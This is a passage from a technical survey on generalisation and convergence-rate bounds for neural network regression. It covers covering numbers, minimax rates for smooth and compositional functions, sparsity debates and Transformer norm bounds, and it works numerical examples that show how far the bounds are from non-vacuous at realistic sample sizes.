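for any distribution of the inputs, including the sample itself. Width does not appear even in a logarithm, and the factor L³·log r in Barron and Klusowski's 2018 bound has become L + log d. In sup norm the bound has an extra factor of order d²·(log(1/ε))². For activations that can be steeper than 1, such as the GELU function common in language models, the bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with depth, though with a base only slightly above 1.

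The true entropy is at least of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)) for ReLU units when the distribution has a density bounded away from zero. For d = 10 the exponent is 1.54, compared with 2 in the upper bound. Under the conditions of Yang and Barron's theorem, the minimax rate lies between n^(−0.565) and n^(−1/2), up to logarithms. The rate for all Lipschitz functions of ten variables is about n^(−0.167), so estimation is much easier if m satisfies the norm bound.

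The unit ball also contains every network whose squared weights add up to at most L + 1 and whose first-layer units each have weights of Euclidean length at most 1 and a constant in [−1, 1]. Weight decay, the usual penalty in training, controls this sum. In the running example, the sum can be at most 4 across 5,700 weights, so a typical weight could be no larger than 0.026.

Nakhleh and Nowak prove that every function of one variable with norm at most 1 in a deep ReLU space has norm at most 2 in the space with one hidden layer, and the factor 2 is the best possible. Depth therefore does little to reduce the norm of such functions, though it can greatly reduce the number of units needed to compute them. For example, composing a triangle function with itself ten times gives a sawtooth with 1,023 kinks, which a network with ten narrow layers can compute but a network with one hidden layer needs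 over a thousand units to match. The norm of this sawtooth is at least 1,023·1,024, or about a million, at every depth. Its slope doubles with each composition, so the oscillations depend on amplification from layer to layer. If we scale the triangle down to half its height or less, repeated composition can shrink it but adds no oscillations.

### Smooth activation functions

A separate approach covers the functions themselves, regardless of how the network produces them. If the activation is smooth and the weights are bounded, the derivatives of the network are bounded too, and a function with bounded derivatives is close to a piecewise polynomial. *Statistically guided deep learning* explains that a cover of the piecewise polynomials can therefore be used to cover the networks.

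Consider one input in [0, 1] and one hidden layer of logistic units,

f(x) = Σ w_j·s(a_j x + c_j), with s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where the |w_j| add up to at most 1 and every |a_j| is at most 10. The slope of s is at most 0.25 and its second derivative at most 0.0963 in absolute value, so |f'| ≤ 2.5 and |f''| ≤ 9.63, however many units there are. We divide [0, 1] into five cells and replace f on each cell by its tangent at the midpoint, which causes an error of at most 0.048. Then we round the value at the midpoint to one of 40 levels and the slope to one of 10. This adds at most 0.05. The cover has 400^5 members, so its entropy at ε = 0.1 is 30 nats, for ten units or ten billion.

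In d dimensions, let C bound the partial derivatives of f of order k. Polynomials of degree k − 1 on cells of side (ε/C)^(1/k) approximate f to an accuracy of order ε, and the number of cells is of order (C/ε)^(d/k). The piecewise polynomials on these cells form a vector space whose dimension is the number of cells times the number of coefficients per cell. Their pseudodimension is at most one more than this dimension, and truncation cannot raise it. The L1 cover on the sample points therefore has entropy of order (C/ε)^(d/k)·log(1/ε). A large k makes the exponent d/k of 1/ε as small as we like.

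But C grows with the weights. Each derivative multiplies by another first-layer weight, so if these weights are as large as A, C is of order A^k and the number of cells contains a factor A^d. Drews and Kohler (2022), in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, analyse networks that add up the outputs of many small parallel logistic networks. They credit the use of metric entropy for such networks to Li, Gu and Ding (2021). They draw the initial first-layer weights from [−n^τ, n^τ] with τ < 1/(d+1), so the factor A^d is below n^(d/(d+1)), which grows more slowly than n. With d = 10 and a million observations, these initial weights can be at most about 3.5.

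Drews and Kohler's theorem requires the number of parallel networks to grow faster than n^r with r ≥ 2d, which in the same setting means more than 10^120 networks. This number does not affect the entropy bound as long as training keeps the weights bounded, which they guarantee by limiting the number of gradient descent steps. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) uses the same kind of cover to derive a convergence rate for gradient descent.

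This approach works best with few inputs. Five cells are enough in the one-variable example, but five per input in ten dimensions make 5^10 cells, almost ten million, with eleven coefficients each. The approach also fails for ReLU networks. Their slopes jump, so they are only Lipschitz, which corresponds to k = 1, and the entropy bound returns to order (C/ε)^d.

### Transformers

A Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, consists of blocks that combine attention, which lets each position in a text use information from the others, with an ordinary layer applied at each position. Norm-based covers extend to Transformers because each of these steps is Lipschitz under suitable assumptions. Sakai and Imaizumi compare three Transformer bounds, which differ in the factor B in front of 1/√n. In the two earlier bounds, B is C^L·L^(3/2) times a norm of the weight matrices, where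 L is the number of blocks and C is the largest factor by which a block can amplify an error. The 2022 bound by Edelman and colleagues uses the sum of the column lengths as the norm. The 2024 bound by Trauger and Tewari uses the sum of all absolute entries, which removes the dependence on the length of the text.

Sakai and Imaizumi use the singular values of each matrix, the factors by which it stretches vectors along perpendicular directions. For an index p between 0 and 2, they add up the p-th powers of the singular values. For p = 2 this sum is the squared Frobenius norm, and for p = 0 it is the rank, the number of non-zero singular values. To cover a matrix, they split its singular values at a threshold. The few values above it form a low-rank matrix, which a grid can cover with few points. The remainder has a small Frobenius norm, so a norm-based cover is enough. Choosing the threshold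 to balance the two parts gives an entropy that grows like ε^(−2p/(p+2)) for a single matrix.

The effect of depth also depends on the index p, because C^L becomes C^(Lp/(p+2)). This factor is C^(L/2) for p = 2 and 1 for p = 0. If every matrix has rank at most q, then B is √(qLr), whereas the bound of Edelman and colleagues gives C^L·L^(3/2)·√(qr). With L = 12 blocks, width r = 768 and rank q = 64, B is 768, while the bound of Edelman and colleagues gives 9,216 when C = 1 and about 38 million when C = 2.

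The bound holds for all choices of p simultaneously, so one can choose a different index for each matrix after training. This adds only a term of order √(L·log(L + log r)/n). The theorem covers a simplified Transformer with a single attention head per block and no residual connections. It requires bounded spectral norms and a Lipschitz activation that is zero at zero.

Sakai and Imaizumi computed the leading factors for BERT Miniatures, a set of small published language models, after adapting the formulas to that architecture. Their factor grew more slowly with depth and width than that of Edelman and colleagues. The best index was p = 0 for every matrix in every model. At p = 0 the bound is essentially the square root of the number of free parameters divided by n, where an r-by-r matrix of rank q has about 2qr free parameters. The attention matrices in these models have rank at most 64,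 which partly explains why p = 0 was best. For the other matrices, the factors in depth and width that come with a positive p outweighed any gain from their decaying singular values. Sakai and Imaizumi expect the full bounds to be vacuous at this scale.

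## Choosing depth and width: the convergence rates that follow

The entropy bounds from rounding weights and from counting sign patterns both grow with depth and width, so on their own they favour the smallest possible network. The oracle inequality also includes the approximation error, which shrinks as the network grows. Apart from constants, the L2 error is at most

approximation error + entropy / n,

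and the best network size makes the two terms about equal. As n increases, the best size increases too, and the speed at which the L2 error then falls is the convergence rate.

### Lipschitz functions of one variable

Ou and Bölcskei carry out this calculation for a regression function m from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] that is 1-Lipschitz, with normal noise of variance σ². They use networks of fixed width r, with weights in [−1, 1] and output truncated to [−1, 1], and let only the depth L grow with n.

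At fixed width, these networks come within a constant times 1/L² of every such m, so the approximation error is of order L^(−4). The entropy from rounding is r²L²·log r + r²L·log(1/ε), and Ou and Bölcskei take a radius ε of order n^(−2/3). With r fixed, this is of order L² + L·log n. If L grows like a power of n, the first term dominates, and the L2 error is at most of order

L^(−4) + L²/n.

The table evaluates this sum at n = 1,000,000 with both constants set to 1.

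| Depth L | Approximation, L^(−4) | Estimation, L²/n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0123 | 0.000009 | 0.0124 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 30 | 0.000001 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two terms are equal when the depth L is n^(1/6). The entropy is then of order n^(1/3), and the L2 error is of order n^(−2/3), which is the minimax rate for this set of functions.

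The constants in the theorem are much larger than 1. The proof requires a width of at least 61 and a depth of more than 122·n^(1/6). For a million observations, the network needs more than 1,220 layers and 4.6 million weights to estimate a function of one variable.

### Removing six logarithms

Kohler and Langer had proved an error bound of order (log n)^6·n^(−2/3) for the same problem. The extra factor (log n)^6 is about seven million at n = 1,000,000, and n^(2/3) overtakes it only at about 25 trillion observations.

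Truncation at a level proportional to log n contributes two of the six logarithms. Kohler and Langer's networks have depth n^(1/6)·log n, and the entropy grows with the square of the depth, which adds two more. The last two are the factor log(Lr) in the pseudodimension and the factor log(1/ε) from the step from pseudodimension to covering number.

Ou and Bölcskei avoid all six logarithms. They truncate at the known bound of 1, and their approximation result does not need the extra log n in the depth. The last two logarithms disappear because the weights lie in [−1, 1], which allows a cover by rounding the weights. With this cover, log(1/ε) multiplies L instead of L², and L·log n is negligible next to L². Kohler and Langer's construction also reaches an accuracy of 1/L², but it needs arbitrarily large weights, which rules out such a cover. Ou and Bölcskei state that their result carries over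 to Lipschitz functions of d variables, but they do not give the proof.

### Smooth functions of several variables

A function is p-smooth if its partial derivatives up to order q exist and those of order q change by at most a constant times |x − z|^s between any two points x and z, where p = q + s and 0 < s ≤ 1. Lipschitz functions have p = 1, and functions with Lipschitz first derivatives have p = 2.

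Kohler and Langer approximate such functions by Taylor polynomials on small cubes. They divide the domain into M^d coarse cubes and each coarse cube into M^d fine ones. The fine cubes have side lengths of order M^(−2), so the error is of order M^(−2p). Their wide construction has on the order of M^d units in each hidden layer, so neighbouring layers share on the order of M^(2d) connections, each of which can store a derivative for one fine cube. Their deep construction has fixed width. Its first M^d layers find the derivatives for the coarse cube that contains x, and the next M^d layers compute the values for the fine cubes inside it one after another.

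Either way, the error is of order (Lr)^(−2p/d) up to logarithms, and the entropy is of order (Lr)². Depth and width are therefore interchangeable as far as the rate is concerned. With a fixed width and W weights, the error falls like W^(−2p/d), compared with W^(−p/d) for wide networks of logarithmic depth, but the entropy grows like W² instead of W. The two effects cancel. Balancing (Lr)^(−4p/d) against (Lr)²/n gives

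Lr = n^(d/(2(2p+d))) and an L2 error of order n^(−2p/(2p+d)),

again up to logarithms. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that this is the minimax rate for p-smooth functions.

The table shows the rate for several dimensions, with all constants set to 1.

| d | p | Rate | Value at n = 1,000,000 | Factor of extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n^(−2/3) | 0.0001 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1 | n^(−1/6) | 0.1 | 64 |
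| 10 | 2 | n^(−2/7) | 0.019 | 11 |
| 100 | 1 | n^(−1/51) | 0.76 | 2.3·10^15 |
| 100 | 2 | n^(−1/26) | 0.59 | 67 million |

If m takes values in [−1, 1], always predicting zero has an L2 error of at most 1. With 100 inputs and p = 1, a million observations hardly improve on that, and reducing the error to 0.1 would take 10^51 observations. This is the curse of dimensionality. Even a grid with only two cells per side has 10^30 cells in 100 dimensions, so almost every cell is empty, and smoothness alone does little to determine m in a cell without data.

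The best network size depends on p, which is unknown in practice. Kohler and Langer suggest fitting networks of several depths and widths on one half of the sample, then choosing the one with the smallest average squared error on the other half. Given the first half, the k fitted networks are fixed functions, so by the argument for finite classes, choosing among them adds only a term of order (log k)/n.

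### The best possible rate

Yang and Barron's theorem shows why no other method can do better. Its equation κ² = log M(κ)/n, where M(κ) is the packing number of the set of possible regression functions, balances the information needed to estimate the regression function m to within about κ against the information in the data. Suppose m is one of M functions that are pairwise more than κ apart but all within a constant multiple of κ of one another. An estimate within κ/2 of m identifies m among them, which takes log M nats. Under normal noise with variance 1, n observations provide at most about nκ² nats for telling these functions apart. If this is much less than log M, every method fails for at least one of them.

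For p-smooth functions, log M(κ) is of order κ^(−d/p), and solving the equation gives Stone's rate. The theorem requires that reducing the radius by some fixed factor raises the entropy by at least a fixed factor. This holds when the entropy grows as a power of 1/κ but fails for parametric classes, whose entropy grows only logarithmically. Yang and Barron also show that some estimator attains the rate, so the entropy of the set of targets determines the minimax rate up to a constant.

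Ou and Bölcskei use this to explain when a covering-number bound has the right order. If a network class comes within ε of every target, its covering number at radius ε is at least the covering number of the targets at radius 4ε, so its entropy cannot be much smaller than that of the targets. Least squares is optimal if the entropy is also not much larger and ε is of the order of κ. The oracle inequality uses a cover of radius ε² instead of ε, but this at most doubles the bound because the entropy of a network class depends on log(1/ε). If the network class has more entropy than the targets by a logarithmic factor, the rate is optimal up to logarithms, as in most earlier results for networks. The argument applies to any class of approximating functions, not only neural networks.

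The covering-number bounds are sharp in that they give the correct power of n for the hardest function in the target set and a network of the right size. They can still be far too large for a particular m or a particular network, and the correct constants are not known.

Schmidt-Hieber also points out that if networks with very few non-zero weights could approximate every p-smooth function well, the oracle inequality would give a rate faster than the minimax rate, which is impossible. Sparse networks with weights in [−1, 1] therefore need at least of order ε^(−d/p)/(L·log(1/ε)) non-zero weights to come within ε of all such functions.

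### Compositions of simple functions

Faster rates in high dimensions require further assumptions about m. Schmidt-Hieber assumes that m is a composition

m = g_q ∘ ... ∘ g_1 ∘ g_0,

where each g_i may have many components, but each component depends on at most t_i variables and is p_i-smooth. In an additive model, for example, m(x) = f_1(x_1) + ... + f_d(x_d). The first step applies a function of one variable to each input, so t_0 = 1. The second step adds up d numbers, so t_1 = d, but addition is infinitely smooth and does not slow the rate.

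Errors in the inner functions pass through the outer ones. A Lipschitz outer function increases them by at most a constant factor, but a rougher one can do more damage. If the outer function is a square root, an inner error of δ can become √δ. Schmidt-Hieber accounts for this with the effective smoothness p_i*, which is p_i multiplied by min(p_l, 1) for every later function g_l. The rate is that of the hardest step,

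φ_n = the largest of n^(−2p_i*/(2p_i* + t_i)) over i = 0, ..., q.

The input dimension d does not appear in the exponent of φ_n. In the additive model with Lipschitz components, φ_n is n^(−2/3), which is 0.0001 for a million observations. For a general Lipschitz function of 100 variables and the same sample size, φ_n would be about 0.76. If the outer function is a square root and the inner functions are Lipschitz functions of one variable, φ_n is n^(−1/2).

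Schmidt-Hieber proves that least squares over sparse ReLU networks with weights in [−1, 1] has an L2 error of order φ_n·L·(log n)². With a depth of order log n, the error is of order φ_n·(log n)³. A lower bound of order φ_n holds for every estimator if the density of X is bounded above and away from zero and no t_i exceeds the number of variables available at any earlier step. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that the logarithmic factors are an artifact of the proof.

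Some classical methods do not benefit from such structure. Schmidt-Hieber considers m(x) = h(x_1 + ... + x_d), where h is p-smooth with p ≤ 1, and estimates m by a series of wavelets, which are products of localised functions of single coordinates. For any choice of which terms to keep, the error is at least of order n^(−2p/(2p+d)), whereas the networks reach n^(−2p/(2p+1)) up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and p = 1, these rates are n^(−1/6) and n^(−2/3).

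### The correction to the depth condition

The version of Schmidt-Hieber's theorem published in 2020 requires the depth to be at least

Σ log_2(4·max(t_i, p_i))·log_2 n,

where the sum runs over the steps of the composition. Schmidt-Hieber and Vu replace this with

Σ (p_i + t_i)/(2p_i* + t_i)·log_2(4·max(t_i, p_i))·log_2 n.

The network for step i divides the domain into about N pieces, where N is of order n^(t_i/(2p_i* + t_i)). Its error has two parts. The first, N^(−p_i/t_i), comes from the size of the pieces. The second, N·2^(−k), comes from computing products with ReLU units, where k is proportional to the depth. The second part is no larger than the first only if k is at least (p_i + t_i)/(2p_i* + t_i)·log_2 n. The original proof used the same k, about log_2 n, for every step, which is large enough only if p_i is at most 2p_i*. The corrected proof chooses N and k separately for each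 step.

When no later function is rougher than Lipschitz, p_i* equals p_i and the new condition is weaker. For a Lipschitz function of ten variables and a million observations, the minimum depth falls from 107 layers to 98. The minimum depth can rise when the outer functions are rough. For example, if p_i = 2, t_i = 1 and the outer function has smoothness ¼, then p_i* = ½ and the contribution of step i increases by half. The convergence rate is the same under both conditions.

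### Are sparse networks necessary?

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires a width of at least order n·φ_n but only about n·φ_n·log n non-zero weights in total. For the additive model with Lipschitz components and a million observations, ignoring constants, that means 100 units per layer and about 1,400 non-zero weights. A fully connected network of this width has 10,000 weights between each pair of neighbouring layers. The entropy bound for the fully connected network, divided by n, is therefore at least of order n·φ_n², which is n^(−1/3) in this example and slower than the rate φ_n = n^(−2/3).

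Schmidt-Hieber argues that networks used in practice are sparse. The image classifier AlexNet has 60 million parameters but was trained on only 1.2 million images, so something other than the parameter count must limit its complexity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, leaves each unit active for only a small fraction of the data, and convolutional layers are equivalent to weight matrices with mostly zero entries. In this theory, the number of non-zero weights is the effective dimension of the model, and one has to choose it carefully.

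In *Discussion of "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"*, which the Annals of Statistics published with the paper, Kohler and Langer argue that sparsity is not necessary. They state that fully connected networks of fixed width reach the same rate, up to a factor of (log n)^4, for a slightly more general set of compositions in which every function has smoothness at least 1. Their full paper uses networks that are deeper by a factor of log n, and the extra factor in its rate is (log n)^6. It also covers networks of logarithmic depth, which need a width of only √(n·φ_n), or 10 units in the additive example. Two neighbouring layers of 10 units have 100 connections between them, which is about n·φ_n, so the fully connected network has about as many weights per layer as the sparse network has non-zero weights in total, up to a logarithm.

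Kohler and Langer also object that least squares is hard to implement when the positions of the non-zero weights are unknown. Pruning methods delete weights from a large trained network, but training the large network takes a lot of computation. A fully connected network can be implemented in about ten lines of code, which they include in their paper.

Kohler and Langer are right that sparsity is not mathematically necessary for the rate. Sparsity does matter when the network is much wider than the problem requires, a case that Schmidt-Hieber's theorem covers and Kohler and Langer's does not.

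The two sides also differ over the size of the weights. Schmidt-Hieber emphasises that weights in [−1, 1] are enough. Kohler and Langer reply that they know of no result in which networks with small weights achieve a better rate than networks whose weights grow at most polynomially in n. Ou and Bölcskei later used bounded weights to remove logarithmic factors from the upper bound. This does not prove that large weights do worse, because the extra factors may come only from the older proof.

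### Inputs near a low-dimensional set

Another assumption restricts the inputs instead of m. For example, photographs of an object on a turntable have thousands of pixel values, but they all lie near a curve because only the angle changes. The L2 error depends only on the inputs that occur, so only the variation of m on that set matters.

Suppose the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension k inside the cube. If the cube is divided into h^(−d) cells of side h, the surface meets only about h^(−k) of them. The p-smooth functions restricted to the surface therefore have entropy of order ε^(−k/p), and least squares over a finite cover of them has an error of order n^(−2p/(2p+k)). For Lipschitz functions of 100 variables on a two-dimensional surface, the rate is n^(−1/2), or 0.001 at a million observations.

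Real inputs lie only near such a surface. If they are up to ρ away from it, the cell count still holds for cells larger than ρ, but the number of smaller cells needed depends on all d dimensions. The best cell size is about n^(−1/(2p+k)), which is 0.03 in this example, so deviations of 0.01 would not matter with a million observations but would with 100 million.

Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* that ReLU networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality when the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface.

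### Constants that grow with the dimension

Rates leave out constants, and these can depend heavily on d. For Lipschitz functions, Kohler and Langer's wide construction requires at least

64·d²·2^d·M^d

units per layer, with M at least 2. For d = 10, the smallest network that the theorem allows has 6.7 billion units per layer. Two neighbouring layers then have 4.5·10^19 connections. Since the entropy bounds count at least one nat per weight, the error bound can fall below 1 only with more observations than that. For d = 100, the minimum width is about 10^66. Kohler and Langer made no attempt to minimise the constants, and their theorem holds only for sufficiently large n.

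In a composition, the exponential factors depend on the number of variables in each component, not on d. A Lipschitz component with two variables needs 1,024·M² units, or about 4,100 at M = 2. For general smooth functions, Jiao and colleagues obtain error bounds whose constants grow only polynomially in d, but the rate in n still slows as d grows unless the inputs or m have additional structure.

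### Counting bits instead of weights

Mao and Xu argue that many claims to have beaten the curse of dimensionality depend on counting parameters. They count bits instead, because the entropy of the target set limits how accurately any method can represent all targets with a given number of bits.

Polynomials with N coefficients approximate functions with p square-integrable derivatives to an accuracy of order N^(−p/d), and deep ReLU networks with N weights reach N^(−2p/d). Polynomials need only of order log N bits per coefficient, whereas the weights in the deep construction that Mao and Xu analyse can be exponentially large in the depth, and their stability bound leads to N² bits per weight. The network then takes N³ bits in total, so its accuracy in terms of the number of bits b is b^(−2p/(3d)). This is worse than b^(−p/d), which is the limit for any method and which polynomials achieve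 up to logarithms.

Mao and Xu note that a better construction might improve the figure for deep networks. Ou and Bölcskei's networks, with weights in [−1, 1], improve it for Lipschitz functions of one variable. They have of order r²L weights, each needing of order L·log r bits. Their error is of order 1/b, where b is the total number of bits, which matches the limit. The apparent gain from depth comes from storing more information in each weight.

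Another claim is that neural networks achieve rates that do not deteriorate with d. Shallow ReLU networks with N parameters approximate the functions in a Barron space, which consists of limits of such networks with bounded total output weight, to an accuracy of order N^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)). Mao and Xu point out that this space has entropy of the same order as the space of functions with (d+3)/2 square-integrable derivatives. For d = 100 that is 51.5 derivatives, a very strong assumption. Networks whose hidden weights are fixed in advance, so that only the output weights depend on the target, reach the same accuracy for those smooth functions. Mao and Xu conclude that the fast rates come from the small target sets and not from the network architecture.

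Their paper deals with approximation and does not consider samples, but Yang and Barron's theorem leads to a similar conclusion for regression. The compositions and low-dimensional inputs above allow fast rates because they make the set of possible regression functions much smaller. The limit applies to the best method for a given set of functions, and a particular method may do much worse. In Schmidt-Hieber's example, wavelets and networks estimate the same functions h(x_1 + ... + x_d), and only the networks come close to the limit.

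## What the bounds give for a concrete network and sample

For the running example, the complexity term in Kohler's oracle inequality is

5,136·(log N + 14)/n,

where N is the L1 covering number at radius 1/(80n). Rounding the weights gives log N of about 205,000 and a complexity term of about 1,055. Counting sign patterns through the pseudodimension gives log N of about 3.5 million and a term of about 18,000. The L2 error cannot exceed 4, so both bounds are vacuous at n = 1,000,000.

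With rounding, the term falls below 4 at about 310 million observations. With sign patterns, it does so at about 6 billion, or about 500 million if we count regions at the sample points directly. A threshold of 4 is lenient, since always predicting zero guarantees an error of at most 1. The rounding bound reaches 1 at 1.3 billion observations.

For comparison, linear regression with 5,700 coefficients has an estimation error of about σ²W/n. This is 0.0057 for σ = 1, the largest noise level possible when responses lie in [−1, 1]. The network's exact estimation error is unknown, but parametric models often behave like linear ones near the best fit when the sample is large, so 0.0057 is a plausible order of magnitude. The rounding bound is larger by a factor of 185,000, which is the product of the constant 5,136 and the 36 nats of entropy per weight.

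### The constant

The constant is 16·214·1.5. The 214 comes from the theorem of Lee, Bartlett and Williamson, and the rest comes from setting ε = 1/2 and a = b = t/2 in it. Three changes inside Kohler's proof reduce it:

- Giving a 99% of the sum a + b instead of half nearly doubles the exponent. The radius, which b determines, becomes 50 times smaller, but this costs only 3.9 nats per weight.
- Bernstein's inequality contributes 140, not 214. The larger number comes from the extra bound on the squares g_f², and it matters only when ε is close to zero.
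- Setting ε = 0.3 instead of 1/2 increases the exponent further. It also lowers the factor on the approximation error from 2 to 1.43.

Together these changes reduce the constant to about 1,250 and the complexity term to about 280.

Avoiding symmetrisation tightens the bound much more. The direct argument with a sup norm cover has the constant 139 and adds 12δ for a cover of radius δ. The bound is smallest at δ = 0.066, where it is about 17.

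The 139 is not sharp either. Its derivation uses the variance bound 16D, where D is the L2 error, instead of the sharper 16D/3. It also replaces the denominator in Bernstein's inequality by a multiple of t + D, which is wasteful when D is small. If we keep both terms, the exponent for β = 1 is

n(t + D)² / (4·(40D/3 + 8t/3)).

This is smallest at D = 0.6t, where it equals 0.06·nt. The constant is therefore 1/0.06, or 16.7. With δ = 0.008 the entropy is 129,000 nats, and the bound is

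16.7·129,000/1,000,000 + 12·0.008 ≈ 2.25.

This is no longer vacuous, but it is still worse than the guarantee for predicting zero.

### The radius

The radius 1/(80n) is small enough for every deviation t ≥ 1/n. But Kohler's proof uses the probability bound only for t above the final value of the complexity term, where a radius of t/80 is enough. To guarantee a complexity term of 4, the radius can therefore be 1/20, whereas 1/(80n) is about 4·10^(−11) at 310 million observations.

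This change reduces the sample size required by the rounding bound from 310 million to about 150 million, and by the sign-pattern bound from 6 billion to 1.4 billion. The sign-pattern bound improves more because its log(1/ε) factor multiplies the pseudodimension, about 148,000, instead of the number of weights, 5,700.

### The worst placement of the points

Kohler's proof averages over the sample points at the end, so the expected covering number could replace the supremum over all placements of those points, as in Pollard's inequality.

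The bounds from rounding and from sign patterns hold for every placement of the inputs, so it is unknown how much using the actual inputs would improve them. Norm-based covers do use the inputs, since their entropy is proportional to the mean squared length of the input vectors. That mean is 10/3 for inputs spread uniformly over [0, 1]^10 and at most 10 for any placement in the cube, so using the actual inputs reduces the entropy by a factor of 3 compared with the worst case.

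### Sup norm covers and amplification

An L2 cover on the sample can be much smaller than a sup norm cover. But for large untruncated networks with bounded weights, the lower bound of Ou and Bölcskei shows that L2 and sup norm distance over the cube give entropies of the same order. The two entropies could still differ by a large constant factor, and the running example allows for one. At δ = 0.008 each weight accounts for 22.6 nats, of which about 17 only offset the worst-case amplification of rounding errors. Without this amplification, the bound would be about 0.6 instead of 2.25.

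Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, construct L2 covers on the actual data for convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. They use Maurey's random draws but count the possible outcomes in two ways. For an ordinary layer with W weights, input vectors of root mean square length ρ and row lengths that add up to at most b, let A = ρ²b²/ε². The entropy is then at most about

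A·log(2W) or 2W·log(1 + A),

whichever is smaller. The second bound contains the norms only inside a logarithm, and it is smaller once A exceeds 2W. For an orthogonal 50-by-50 layer with ρ² = 10/3 and ε = 0.1, the first gives 7.1 million nats and the second 68,000. That is 27 nats per weight for a single layer, more than the 20 that the grid cover needs for the whole network at that radius. This L2 cover therefore gains nothing here.

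Adding noise removes most of the amplification. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) studies sigmoid networks in which every layer adds Gaussian noise to its output and the prediction is the average over the noise. Two outputs at distance Δ then become two overlapping distributions. Their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, is at most Δ/(2σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Later layers cannot increase this distance, so the errors from different layers only add.

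The resulting entropy bound does not depend on the size of the weights, and the bound per weight depends on depth only through a logarithm. With 50 units per layer, σ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the bound for each weight after the first layer is about 28 nats with three hidden layers and 32 with thirty. The grid cover for ReLU networks gives 20 and 128 nats at the same depths. Noise therefore lowers the bound for deep networks but not for the running example, and the proof requires a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU.

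### Logarithmic factors

For a linear class with V coefficients, localised chaining removes the logarithm of n and leaves a bound of about 390σ²V/n. With V = 5,700 and σ = 1, this is 2.2, almost the same as the 2.25 from a single cover, because at this sample size the constant from chaining is about as large as the logarithm it removes. Extending the argument to networks would require small covers of the functions near m, which rounding does not provide.

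The table collects the results for the running example. The last two bounds include the 12δ for the radius.

| Argument | Constant | Entropy in nats | Bound at n = 1,000,000 | n for a bound below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler, sign patterns through the pseudodimension | 5,136 | 3,500,000 | 18,000 | 6 billion |
| Kohler, regions counted directly | 5,136 | 262,500 | 1,350 | 500 million |
| Kohler, rounding | 5,136 | 205,000 | 1,055 | 310 million |
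| Kohler, rounding, better choice of a, b and ε | 1,250 | 226,000 | 280 | 78 million |
| Direct, sup norm cover | 139 | 117,000 | 17 | 4.6 million |
| Direct, sharper variance and exponent | 16.7 | 129,000 | 2.25 | 550,000 |

The last bound is still about 400 times the linear regression figure. Most of the excess comes from the 22.6 nats per weight, and the rest comes from the constant 16.7.

### Two meanings of "tight"

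Theorists call a bound tight if it has the right exponent of n, so that it falls as fast as the worst-case error. A bound that is tight in this sense may still be far from the actual error at the sample size a practitioner has, and more data does not close the gap. In the running example, guaranteeing a complexity term of 0.01 takes 140 billion observations with the rounding bound with constant 5,136 and 280 million with the best bound in the table. Linear regression needs 570,000 by the formula σ²W/n.

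A constant C in front of log N/n has the same effect as dividing the sample size by C, so with C = 5,136 a million observations are equivalent to about 195 with C = 1. The constant also distorts the choice of architecture. For Lipschitz functions of one variable and networks of fixed width, the error bound has the form L^(−4) + C·L²/n, which is smallest at depth L = (2n/C)^(1/6). At a million observations, this depth is 11 layers for C = 1 and between two and three for C = 5,136. The bound at the best depth falls like n^(−2/3) in both cases, but it is about 300 times larger for C = 5,136.

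Some theorems leave the scale out entirely. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) restates a 2020 result by Simsekli and colleagues, which holds "for n large enough". If the loss lies between 0 and B and changes by at most K times any change in the weights, the generalisation error is at most about

B·√(2·W·log(nK²)/n)

for a cube of weight vectors. With B = 4 and K of about 100 million, the formula gives 3.0 in the running example. But the theorem gives no threshold for n, so this value guarantees nothing at a million observations. The survey describes such bounds as vacuous for the very large networks used in practice.

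### Evaluations on trained networks

Published evaluations mostly compare bounds with each other. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) evaluates covering-number bounds, including new ones that are tighter when the weight matrices have low rank, on two image datasets. For MNIST (handwritten digits), the networks had three non-linear hidden layers of 300 to 700 units. For CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), they had three convolutional layers and five fully connected layers of 100 to 1,000 units.

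As the width increased from 300 to 700 units, the new bounds for CIFAR-10 and the test error stayed roughly constant, while the bound based on counting parameters grew in proportion to the width. The plots leave out constants and logarithms, which the paper describes as standard practice, so they show which bound grows more slowly but not whether any bound is below 1.

The omitted factors are large. One theorem in the paper contains 480·(B + 1)·log n/√n, where B is the largest possible loss. For B = 1 and the 60,000 MNIST training images, this expression is 43. Even if every other factor equals 1, the term falls below 1 only at about 360 million images. The constant 480 is the product of 12 from Dudley's integral, √96 (about 10) from the covering bound, and two factors of 2 from later steps.

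Fathollah Pour (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes of Functions*, a master's thesis on the same noisy networks, asks how many samples a bound needs before it becomes non-vacuous. The method keeps the trained network and its training loss fixed and imagines copying the training set until the training loss plus the bound falls to 1. With a single cover, this happens at about

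3,600·log N/(1 − training loss)²

samples, so the constant is of the same order as Kohler's, although the bound here is for classification.

Fathollah Pour trained sigmoid networks on 59,000 MNIST images, with two to five hidden layers and 64 to 1,500 units per layer. The baseline had three hidden layers of 250 units. For this network, the two best bounds (one for noisy networks and one based on rounding) required roughly 10^11 to 10^12 samples, more than a million times the size of the training set. The bounds based on the pseudodimension and on spectral norms required far more, up to around 10^33 for some of the networks. An older norm-based bound required more than 10^100.

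The bounds that count weights are tighter than the norm-based ones even for the widest networks. At 1,500 units per layer, the spectral entropy bound contains a factor of about 10^9 from the product of norms and another factor of 40,000 from the accuracy term 1/ε². The thesis puts the number of parameters at about 5·10^9, but a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,500 units and ten outputs has only 5.7 million weights. The advantage of counting weights is therefore even larger than the thesis suggests.

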